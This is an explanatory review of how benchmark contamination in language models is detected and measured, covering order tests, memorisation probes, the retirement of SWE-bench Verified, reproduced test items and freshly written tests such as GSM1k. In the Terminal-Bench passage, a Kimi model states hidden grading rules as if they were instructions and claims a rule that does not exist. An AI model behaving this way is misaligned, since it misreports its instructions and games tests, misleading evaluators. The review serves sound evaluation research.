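The p-value is the chance that the published order would rank at least this high if the model had never seen the file. If the checker tries 99 shuffles and the published order ranks above all of them, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If four shuffles rank above it, p is 5/100, or 0.05, the conventional limit for calling a result significant.

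This version can never give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would require an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer to split the list into blocks and shuffle the questions within each one. For every block they calculate

s = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders

For a model that has not seen the test, s should average zero. Suppose s averages 0.6 over 50 blocks, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√50, or 0.28, so the average is 2.1 standard errors above zero and p is about 0.02. If s averaged 2 instead, p would be about 3 in a billion, without extra shuffles.

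To check the detection test, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, most of them with about 1,000 questions. The three test sets that appeared once went undetected, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. Every set that appeared at least ten times gave a p-value below one in ten billion. In a second experiment, the detection test began to find some sets at two copies, and the researchers put the detection threshold at around four.

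Oren and colleagues then tested four open models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The p-values for GSM8K were 0.59 for Llama 2 7B and 0.51 for Mistral 7B. The lowest value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With some 30 tests, one or two values would fall below 0.05 by chance, and after allowing for this, they regard even 0.001 as borderline. Values for MMLU were fairly low for both Llama 2 and Mistral, but at least 14 of its 57 subject files seem not to be in random order. A model might assign a higher probability to the published order of such a file without having seen it.

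The order test detects only word-for-word copies of a benchmark that keep the questions in their original order. Bordt and colleagues scattered individual questions at random through their training data and raised one model's score by 54 points. The order test would presumably have missed this.

### When only the answers are visible

Someone who can see only a model's answers can give it part of a test item, such as the first half of a question, and compare its completion with the real text. An exact match suggests that the model was trained on the item, though it may have guessed a short ending from the first half. A mismatch is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can benefit from training on text that it can't recite.

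Another version removes one of the wrong options from a multiple-choice question. The model sees the rest of the question, including which answer is right, and must write the missing option. Knowing the subject should not help much, since many wrong options are possible. Reddy M and Karmakar gave this test to six models, which on average reproduced the missing option word for word 14.2% of the time.

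They assume the chance of an exact match by luck is about zero, which is too low for MMLU. Some of its questions ask whether two statements are true and offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Anyone who sees three of these can work out the fourth. The 14.2% therefore includes both memorized options and easy guesses, in unknown proportions.

Their headline figure of 72.5% is weaker still. A question counts as memorised if the model supplies at least half the words of the missing option, or correctly fills in one blanked word in the question. A fluent reader could often guess the blanked word from context. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest combined figure, 76.6%, although it never produced an exact match on either task. A fault in how the researchers collected R1's answers seems a likelier explanation than the unusual kind of memory they propose, because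 they also recorded it as getting only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions right, barely above guessing.

To look for contamination, Song and colleagues had models delete details from 100 multiple-choice questions, reword them and add irrelevant text. They then combined several damaged versions of each question before asking for an answer. Many models did better on these combinations than on a single faithful restatement, which the researchers attribute to memorization of the test. But the combined versions may restore details missing from any one of them, and with 100 questions a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

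Benchmark creators can get much firmer evidence if they mark the test data before releasing it. *DyePack*, by Cheng, Wang and colleagues, adds marked items with randomly chosen target answers, which a model that did not train on the file can match only by luck. With eight independent markers and four equally likely answers to each, for example, the chance of matching six or more is 277/65,536, or 0.4%. The checker therefore knows the false-alarm rate in advance and doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. The method can't help with older benchmarks, which already circulate without markers.

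### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks contain longer and more distinctive text to look for. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real repairs to open-source Python software. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

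One problem was the quality of the tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name not given in the task description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features not mentioned in the description.

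That makes about 82 flawed tasks, a sixth of the benchmark. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be around 84%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%. A model could pass such tasks more easily if it had seen the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. The model could have learned this from public release notes, without seeing a copy of the benchmark.

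The other reason was more direct evidence of contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over 15 turns, to see what they could recall. Each model could reproduce official fixes or task descriptions for some tasks. Claude quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini, given only a task's ID, produced details of both the description and the fix.

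GPT-5 could see the official repair and might have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for them. The result shows that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model could recall or how much the scores would fall without them. OpenAI moved to SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found rarer and milder cases and no model produced a complete repair word for word. The research organisation Epoch AI now puts the label "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it publishes its own results.

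### The continuation study

Qin, Xie and colleagues obtained stronger evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), without giving the models any hints. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a question. After answering, the model tends to write more questions in the same format, because it has learned only to continue text. Evaluation software normally stops the model after its answer. Qin and colleagues let it continue and compared the extra questions with the rest of the test.

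Some of the models wrote out real test questions. After answering problem 66 of HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote problems 67 to 70 in order, with the official solutions, although none of these problems was in the prompt. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original.

The researchers ran this check on four base models and 20 benchmarks. They counted an item only if the model wrote the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the official answer in one place. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, the whole official program had to match, so a different working program did not count. For GSM8K, only the question and the final number had to match, though some outputs also included the worked solution.

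They then recomputed each model's ordinary benchmark scores with every reproduced item marked wrong. The first six rows of the table show how much of a test each model reproduced, and the last two show the effect on the model's average score.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
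| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with reproduced items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The ERNIE results are very hard to explain unless the model was trained on the tests. A model might invent a plausible arithmetic problem, but it could not invent 80% of the GSM8K test word for word. It is unknown how the tests got into the training data, and the study does not show that anyone included them deliberately.

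Small percentages are harder to interpret. All four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can work out the other, so Qin and colleagues say these matches are not evidence of a leak. They still counted the matched items as wrong when they recomputed the averages, which accounts for about a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss and more than a third of Hy3's 1.3-point loss.

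The method can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, with stricter tests and sometimes different official solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of its questions, but only 6.1% together with the official solution, so the strict rule left most of them out. The output limit also varied, from 256 tokens per prompt for MMLU to 4,096 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The shorter limit may partly explain the low figure for MMLU. Qin and colleagues point out that a result of zero does not show the training data were clean.

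### What the recomputed scores mean

The recomputed score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because reproduced questions earn no credit, even those the model could have solved without having seen them. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91.2% to 17.2%, but with 80.1% of the test disqualified, even a perfect model could score no more than 19.9%. If the other questions are clean, ERNIE's score without the leak would lie between 17.2% and 91.2%, a range too wide to be very informative.

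ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it did not reproduce gives a better idea of its ability. On GSM8K, it answered about 86% of these correctly, compared with 92% of those it reproduced. On GPQA, the figures were 50% and 76%, a much larger gap. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the full GPQA test, so ERNIE's apparent lead of at least eight points may have come entirely from the leak. These comparisons are rough because the questions a model can reproduce may also be easier.

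Even the lower bound doesn't hold if some of the remaining questions leaked without being detected. ERNIE's recomputed score on HumanEval+ is 78.7% under the strict rule. If the rule disqualifies every problem whose question ERNIE reproduced, whether or not the solution matched, the score falls to 1.2% and the overall average to 60.93.

Qin and colleagues emphasise that ERNIE falls from first to last among the four models after the adjustment. This doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest, because the recomputed scores are lower bounds, and the bound is much looser for a model with many leaked items. On MATH-500, where the strict rule found no leaks in any model, ERNIE scored 74.6% and the next best model scored 69.2%. It is safer to conclude that ERNIE's original lead is not evidence of greater ability.

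### Recalling hidden test rules

The continuation method suits base models, which readily write more questions, whereas chatbots and coding agents usually stop when they finish a task. But an agent can reveal contamination while it works by following a rule that appears only in the hidden tests.

Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported this behaviour in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. According to Qin and colleagues, the model stated hidden grading rules as though they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task so that its instructions contradicted such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule.

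Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. When the models solved 63 tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules in nine and K3 in one. If the two models were equally prone to this, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers also wrote an opening for each model's reasoning that led it to list its instructions. With that opening, K3.1 Pro listed possible hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks and K3 in six.

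One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The task gave no limits for the voices, but K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Standard ranges appear in any harmony textbook, so this example is weaker than it looks. In another task, measuring radioactivity in food, the model considered an extra correction but rejected it because, it said, the instructions prohibited it. The instructions contained no such rule, and the tests accepted the model's answer.

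General knowledge can't easily explain the difference between the two models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a further post-trained version of K3, so both should know the same textbooks. This suggests that the difference comes from something in the later training, which could be the hidden tests themselves or solutions written by a person or another model that had seen them. In the repeat experiment, a program identified the rules the model may have recalled, and some of these may be lucky guesses. Neither study measures how much the recalled rules raised the model's Terminal-Bench score.

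### When detection fails

All these methods work best when a model has memorised the exact text, but many leaks don't cause that. *DVD* (2026) found that common detectors performed poorly and inconsistently when the training data contained reworded test questions. It proposes looking instead at how much a model's answers to the same question vary.

The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated, using six mathematics and science benchmarks. When the contamination came in the last stage of training, most detectors did little better than guessing. The best method from their earlier tests averaged an AUROC of only 58.7%, even though one model's average score had risen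 from 48.4% to 60.1% after contamination.

Detectors compare a model's confidence on questions it was trained on with its confidence on similar questions it has not seen. In these experiments, confidence rose on both, apparently because the models had learned how to approach that kind of problem. A detector designed to recognise memorised text then fails because it finds no difference in confidence, even though the model's score has gone up.

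Later training can also make a leak harder to detect. Wang and colleagues found that a simple detector based on the model's loss had an AUROC of 75.5% on one contaminated model. This fell to about 61% after reinforcement learning on clean problems, and it continued to fall with more training. The contaminated model nevertheless kept part of its advantage from the leak. It scored 8.8 points above a clean model before the reinforcement learning and 5.0 points above it after both models had been trained this way.

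Leaks during reinforcement learning are also hard to detect. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), a variant of Min-K% scored between 0.21 and 0.42 on one set of problems, where guessing would score 0.5. The paper's own method, which has the model criticise its first answer, did better than guessing. Wang and colleagues found that adding test questions to a short run of reinforcement learning did not noticeably raise scores, so some undetected leaks may be harmless.

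In some contamination tests, a model has to pick an original passage from among altered copies, and success is taken as a sign of memory. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether recent models reason too well for this method, since they may be able to work out which version is the original without remembering it.

A systematic review of 55 studies concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), an essay arguing that human-level AI is impossible, cites the review, but the review's conclusion agrees with the experiments above.

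A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. A model that writes out dozens of test questions with their official answers has, beyond reasonable doubt, seen them. When a detector finds nothing, the test may be absent from the training data, or the detector may test for the wrong trace. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers who report "no contamination detected" also state their method and what access they had, and not present the result as proof that the data were clean. To make outside checks more informative, Wang and colleagues ask developers to publish copies of a model from intermediate stages of training, so that others can test them before later stages weaken the evidence.

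## Do scores hold on newly written questions?

Searches for leaked text can miss a leak, but if a leak has raised a model's scores, the model should score lower on questions it cannot have seen. Researchers therefore write fresh tests, which are new questions meant to match an existing benchmark in kind and difficulty. A lower score on a fresh test may mean that the original score was inflated. It may also mean that the new questions are harder, which researchers have found surprisingly difficult to rule out.

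### The ImageNet precedent

The best-known example of retesting on new data comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s researchers competed to write programs that could name the object in each one. They compared their programs on the same test images every year, so many people suspected that later programs had become good at those images in particular. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected photographs from the same period and the same source, the photo-sharing site Flickr, and had crowd workers check the labels under nearly the original instructions.

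Every program did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points, but their ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, an early program, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

Here A is the score the program would get on an unlimited supply of images like the old ones, and B is the score it would get on an unlimited supply like the new ones. The first part includes any advantage from tuning programs to the old test. The second is the difference in difficulty between the old and new images. The third is chance variation, which is at most about one point with 10,000 new images.

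The stable ranking helps to separate the effect of tuning from that of difficulty. Later programs came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test, so they should have lost the most if tuning had inflated the scores. They lost slightly less than earlier programs, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every program's score by the same amount.

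Slightly harder images would explain both the drop and the stable ranking. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration, each program has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The program's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. Raising the average difficulty μ lowers the number in the outer brackets by the same amount for every program, so the order stays the same. Lowering it by 0.34 would take AlexNet from 56.5% to 43.0% and the best program from 82.9% to 72.9%, both within about a point of the real results.

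Small choices in building the test changed its difficulty a great deal. The researchers recorded what share of crowd workers agreed that each photograph showed the intended object. When they kept only the photographs with the highest agreement, the programs scored 2 points above their old results on average, but when they matched the agreement rates of the original test, the programs scored 12 points below. It is not fully clear why the matched photographs were so much harder. It may be because each rate came from as few as ten workers, so some unclear photographs would have passed by luck.

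Language models could still behave differently, because they learn from web text that may contain the test itself, while the ImageNet programs learned from a fixed set of training images. The ImageNet study suggests testing many models to find out why scores drop on new questions. If the new questions are harder, all the scores should drop, whereas a leak should produce a drop only in the models that trained on the original test.

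### GSM1k

Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models, applied the idea to GSM8K and produced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. In one problem, Marge earns $15 an hour, works 30 hours a week and wants to know how many weeks she must work to buy a $3,600 car (the answer is 8).

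People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one with a set number of steps, which Scale chose to roughly match the distribution in GSM8K. A second person solved the problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. Zhang and colleagues then removed another 170 to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. The project cost about $180,000.

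To check that the new problems resembled those in GSM8K, the researchers paid people to pick out the one new problem from a set of five, with the other four taken from GSM8K. The participants chose correctly 21.83% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. The new problems therefore look like the old ones, though they could still be harder.

The direct checks of difficulty were weaker. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. The new problems may be slightly easier, but the test had too few people and problems to detect a difference of several points. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed. One, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of each set, so its nearly equal scores are weak evidence that the sets are equally difficult.

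They then tested 63 models. The table shows some of the results. A negative drop means the model did better on the new problems. The last column comes from a second run, which used solved examples from outside GSM8K in the prompt and a slightly different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
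| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium 128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
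| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The largest drop was 8 points, according to the version of the paper in the conference proceedings. Scale's page about the paper still gives an earlier figure of 13.

Scores dropped most consistently for Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models. With the standard prompt, the six Phi models lost between 1.1 and 6.3 points, and every Mistral model except the largest lost between 0.9 and 3.5. Zhang and colleagues saw a weaker pattern in the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed almost no drop.

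### How large must a drop be?

Even if GSM1k matched GSM8K perfectly, a model's two scores would differ by chance. For scores p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ problems, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error of the difference between scores on the 1,319 old problems and the 1,205 new ones is 1.6 points for a model that scores about 80%. A drop must therefore exceed 3.1 points, or 1.96 standard errors, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold is 3.9 points for a model that scores 50% and 2.0 points for one that scores 93%.

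By this criterion, scores dropped significantly for 17 of the 63 models with the standard prompt and rose significantly for two. Chance alone would produce one or two of each. The p-values printed in the paper make significance easier to reach because they are one-sided, though the caption calls them two-tailed.

With the second prompt, 12 models scored significantly lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but only five of them had also done so with the standard prompt. For DeepSeek-Math 7B RL, changing the prompt reversed the direction of the gap. It scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 3.1 points higher on GSM1k with the standard prompt, but 76.0% on GSM8K and 6.4 points lower on GSM1k with the second. Trouble with the answer format probably lowered its scores with the standard prompt and hid the drop.

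The evidence that some models have inflated scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence against most individual models. The scores of Math-Shepherd and Yi 6B Chat dropped clearly with both prompts. Phi-3 Medium 128k's score did not, and the result from one prompt is not enough to show that its GSM8K score is inflated.

### Is GSM1k simply harder?

If the new problems were harder, the strongest models' scores would fall the least, even without contamination. In the skill model from the ImageNet study, an increase in difficulty that lowers one model's score from 50% to 45% would lower GPT-4o's from 93.1% to about 91.3%. The small drops among the strongest models therefore do not, by themselves, show that the two sets are equally difficult.

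Comparing models with similar GSM8K scores is more informative, because a general increase in difficulty should affect both models about equally. Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo both scored about 75% on the old problems, but on the new ones Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped 6.2 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped 0.9. Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B both scored about 56% on the old problems, but Phi-2 dropped 6.3 points and Llama 2 70B dropped 0.8. With the second prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Phi-2 again scored lower on the new problems, while the other two scored slightly higher.

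Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models' scores held up. Their developers may have been more careful about contamination, or the models may be able to solve new problems of this kind whether or not they have seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second because Mistral Large's score held up while those of Mistral's smaller models did not, and the company seems unlikely to have protected only its largest model. A leak also adds little to a strong model's score, at most seven points if the model can solve 93% of the problems without having seen them. A drop near zero is therefore good evidence that the score reflects real ability, but weak evidence that the training data were clean.

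Models whose scores dropped could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

### What caused the drops?

If the models had memorised GSM8K, those with the largest drops should also find its text unusually predictable. Zhang and colleagues measured this as the average log-probability per character of the test problems. Adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens and dividing by the number of characters c makes it possible to compare models that divide text into tokens differently:

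(1/c) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

The relationship was positive but loose. The paper's abstract reports a squared rank correlation (Spearman's r²) of 0.36, while its analysis gives 0.36 as the correlation itself. The second version is more consistent with the paper's Kendall's tau of 0.29, another measure of rank agreement. If the correlation is 0.36, predictability accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking of the drops.

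Some models do not fit the pattern. GSM8K was less predictable to Mixtral 8x22B than to any other model and most predictable to its fine-tuned version, yet the two models' scores dropped by similar amounts. The test was predictable to the Llemma models, whose training data are public and contain a few GSM8K problems, but their scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd's score dropped considerably even though the test was not very predictable to it. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grader passed on information about the correct reasoning for GSM8K problems.

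They also suggest that developers may have collected training data resembling GSM8K, or chosen among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. A newly written test can detect only part of the effect, because gains from training on similar problems, like Olmo 3's gains on the murder mysteries, would partly carry over to GSM1k.

GSM1k was also private only for a time. Scale had to send the problems to other companies to test their models, and it promised to publish the set by June 2025. Anyone testing a newer model would need to check whether its training data include GSM1k.

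### MMLU-CF

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) produced a much larger replacement for MMLU in *MMLU-CF*, where "CF" stands for "contamination-free". GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the new test, a drop of 14.6 points. The researchers present the lower score as a sign that the new test is free of contamination.

Most of the drop probably has other causes. The researchers wanted a harder test, so they asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of questions from 0 to 9 and chose mainly those around 6. Nearly a third of MMLU's questions rate below 4. The researchers also started from 2.7 million existing questions, which a program had extracted from public web pages. They filtered these and rewrote the ones they kept, but a model may well have seen the originals.

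GPT-4o's scores at each stage of the rewriting help to divide up the drop:

| Version of the questions | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|
| Selected questions, before rewriting | 79.8% |
| Reworded | 78.6% |
| Reworded, with the options in a new order | 77.9% |
| Also with "None of the other choices" replacing an option in some questions | 73.4% |

More than half of the 14.6-point drop, 8.2 points, was present before any questions were rewritten. Another 4.5 points came from the last change, which makes questions harder for anyone because the right answer may no longer be listed. Rewording and reordering, which should not affect a person who knows the subject, lowered scores by only 1.9 points. The total drop is therefore a poor measure of how much contamination has inflated MMLU scores.

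The comparison between models is also hard to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B was a point ahead of Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU and 2.8 points behind it on the new test. Llama may have had more exposure to MMLU, but the reversal could also come from the new test's different mix of subjects, since Qwen did much better on the mathematics questions.

MMLU-CF has a good way to detect future leaks. Zhao and colleagues divided 20,000 questions into two similar halves, one public and one secret. Before they released the public half, nearly every model's scores on the two halves were within one point of each other. If a later model does clearly better on the public half, harder questions in the secret half cannot be the reason. For a model scoring about 70%, a gap of 1.3 points would be statistically significant.

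### A test rebuilt after the fact

Most benchmarks have no unpublished questions. For these, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, propose a "retro-holdout", a set of questions written years later that should be indistinguishable from an unpublished part of the original. They made one for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit popular false beliefs.

Haimes and colleagues could copy only part of TruthfulQA. Its creators had chosen many of the questions by discarding those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection. The copy therefore covers only questions about common misconceptions that had not gone through this filter.

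Their new questions had to pass four checks:

- People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% by chance.
- A small language model trained to tell old questions from new ones was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% by chance.
- The new questions were about as similar to one another in meaning as the old ones, judging by their embeddings.
- Three models that the researchers treat as older than TruthfulQA had similar scores on both sets.

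The new set passes each check if the researchers find no significant difference. Small samples make the checks easier to pass because they often fail to reveal a real difference. The scores of the three older models differed by 1.3, 1.2 and 3.3 points between the sets, with margins of error of 2.8, 7.4 and 8.0 points. The new questions could therefore be several points harder and still pass.

Among 20 more recent models, some scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-3.5 dropped 13.1 points, GPT-4 dropped 11.1 and Mistral 7B dropped 8.5. A difference in difficulty may explain part of each drop, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Haimes and colleagues also compared these three drops with results from an earlier experiment in which the models filled in missing answers from TruthfulQA. Mistral 7B had reproduced the exact text most often but had the smallest drop. Three models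 are too few to show whether the two measures usually disagree.

The results support the claim that the public scores were too high. They don't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that developers game evaluations when nobody supervises them, because an accidental leak would produce the same drop in scores as a deliberate one.

### Questions dated after training

Another approach uses questions that people write for other purposes. LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new problems from programming contests, and LiveBench draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news. MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. Since each question has a date, evaluators can compare a model's scores on questions written before and after its training data ends. According to Zhao and colleagues, this comparison on LiveCodeBench showed that some models,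 including one from DeepSeek, scored lower on the later questions.

Contests also vary in difficulty, so a drop in score after the cutoff date is not enough to show contamination. The checker needs a second model for comparison. Suppose model A's training data end in June, and its score falls from 60% on problems from the spring to 45% on those from the autumn. Model B's training data end the previous December, so it can't have seen either group, and its score falls from 50% to 45%. Model B's fall suggests that the autumn problems are about five points harder. Contamination is the obvious explanation for the other ten points of model A's fall.

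This assumes that the harder problems affect both models equally, which is only roughly true. The dates can also be misleading, because companies don't always disclose when their training data end and may continue post-training on more recent material. And a new contest problem can be a variation on an old one.

There are often few new questions. The AIME, an American math competition often used to test reasoning models, has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Questions with known release dates are still useful for testing claims about training methods, since some gains reported on the 2024 AIME disappeared on the 2025 problems.

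### Does secrecy help?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer tell the best models apart. It found that 29 were highly saturated, and that private benchmarks did not differ meaningfully in saturation from public ones.

They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

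R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

saturation = exp(−R²)

Saturation is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives a saturation of 0.92.

Akhtar and colleagues take their finding as a warning against relying on secrecy. They think developers can adapt models to a test's general style and format without seeing its questions. This is plausible, but their data do not show that it happened.

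Genuine improvement would produce the same finding. If the five best models have all mastered a subject, they will score about the same on it whether or not the questions are secret. The study measures how close the top scores are, and contaminated scores can be close together or far apart. A private benchmark could therefore saturate as quickly as a public one and still measure ability much more accurately.

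The comparison also includes only four private benchmarks out of 60. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the true share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%, so the comparison could miss even a large benefit from keeping benchmarks private.

The measure depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its number of questions. MATH-500 then counts as having about 22 questions. Using all 500 would lower its saturation from 0.92 to 0.14, which is "low" on the paper's scale. When the researchers drop this adjustment, the ranking of benchmarks changes little, but only 18% stay in the same category.

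The study is therefore not a good reason to publish test questions. Secrecy is still the simplest way to keep exact copies out of training data, though it can fail, as it did for CursorBench. It also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes. OpenAI could find the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it had access to the hidden tests and official solutions. If a benchmark is fully private, everyone else has to trust the owner to do such checks.

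### Answers that nobody had published

A model cannot have memorised an answer that has never been public, so researchers can, for example, test it on a calculation they have just finished, before they publish the solution. The model may still have learned the methods from published work, as a human expert would.

Tests made of newly written questions are likely to be small. With 50 problems, the standard error at a score of 80% is 5.7 points, which is too large to distinguish two models of similar ability. The official answers also need careful checking, since no outsider has had the chance to find mistakes in them.

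Forecasting contests offer stronger protection against leaks than newly written questions, because the correct answers do not yet exist when a model responds. Luck can still raise a score, especially in a contest with few questions. Forecasting also depends on finding and weighing current news. If the model can search the web, the score measures the whole system, including its search tools, rather than the language model alone.

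A forecasting question also can't be reused for later models once the event has happened, because the answer is in the news and soon in the training data. A fair comparison of two models requires entering both in the same contest before the answers are known.

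## Do scores hold when familiar questions are changed or graded more strictly?

New tests are expensive to write, and they may be harder or easier than the original. Researchers can instead alter existing questions. If they change only the names and numbers in an arithmetic problem, a model that has learned the method should still solve it, but one that has memorised the answer should not. Researchers can also compare results on each altered question with results on its original.

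### Turning a question into a template

One GSM8K problem describes a collection of toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a new tube of bouncy balls. There are 62 toys in all, so the tube holds 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. To make a template, a researcher replaces the numbers with variables:

bouncy balls = total − (blocks + animals + rings)

Each variable needs a range, and some templates need further conditions, such as that a division gives a whole number. A program can then produce as many versions as the researcher wants by changing the names, drawing new values and calculating the new answer. For example, with 46 blocks, 23 animals, 12 rings and 190 toys in all, the answer is 190 − (46 + 23 + 12) = 109.

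Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 GSM8K test problems and generated 50 versions of each. They reviewed ten versions per template by hand and looked again at any question that fewer than two models solved. They also made a set in which each problem contained an extra clause that had no bearing on the answer. These are some of their results for 25 models:

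| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | 29.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
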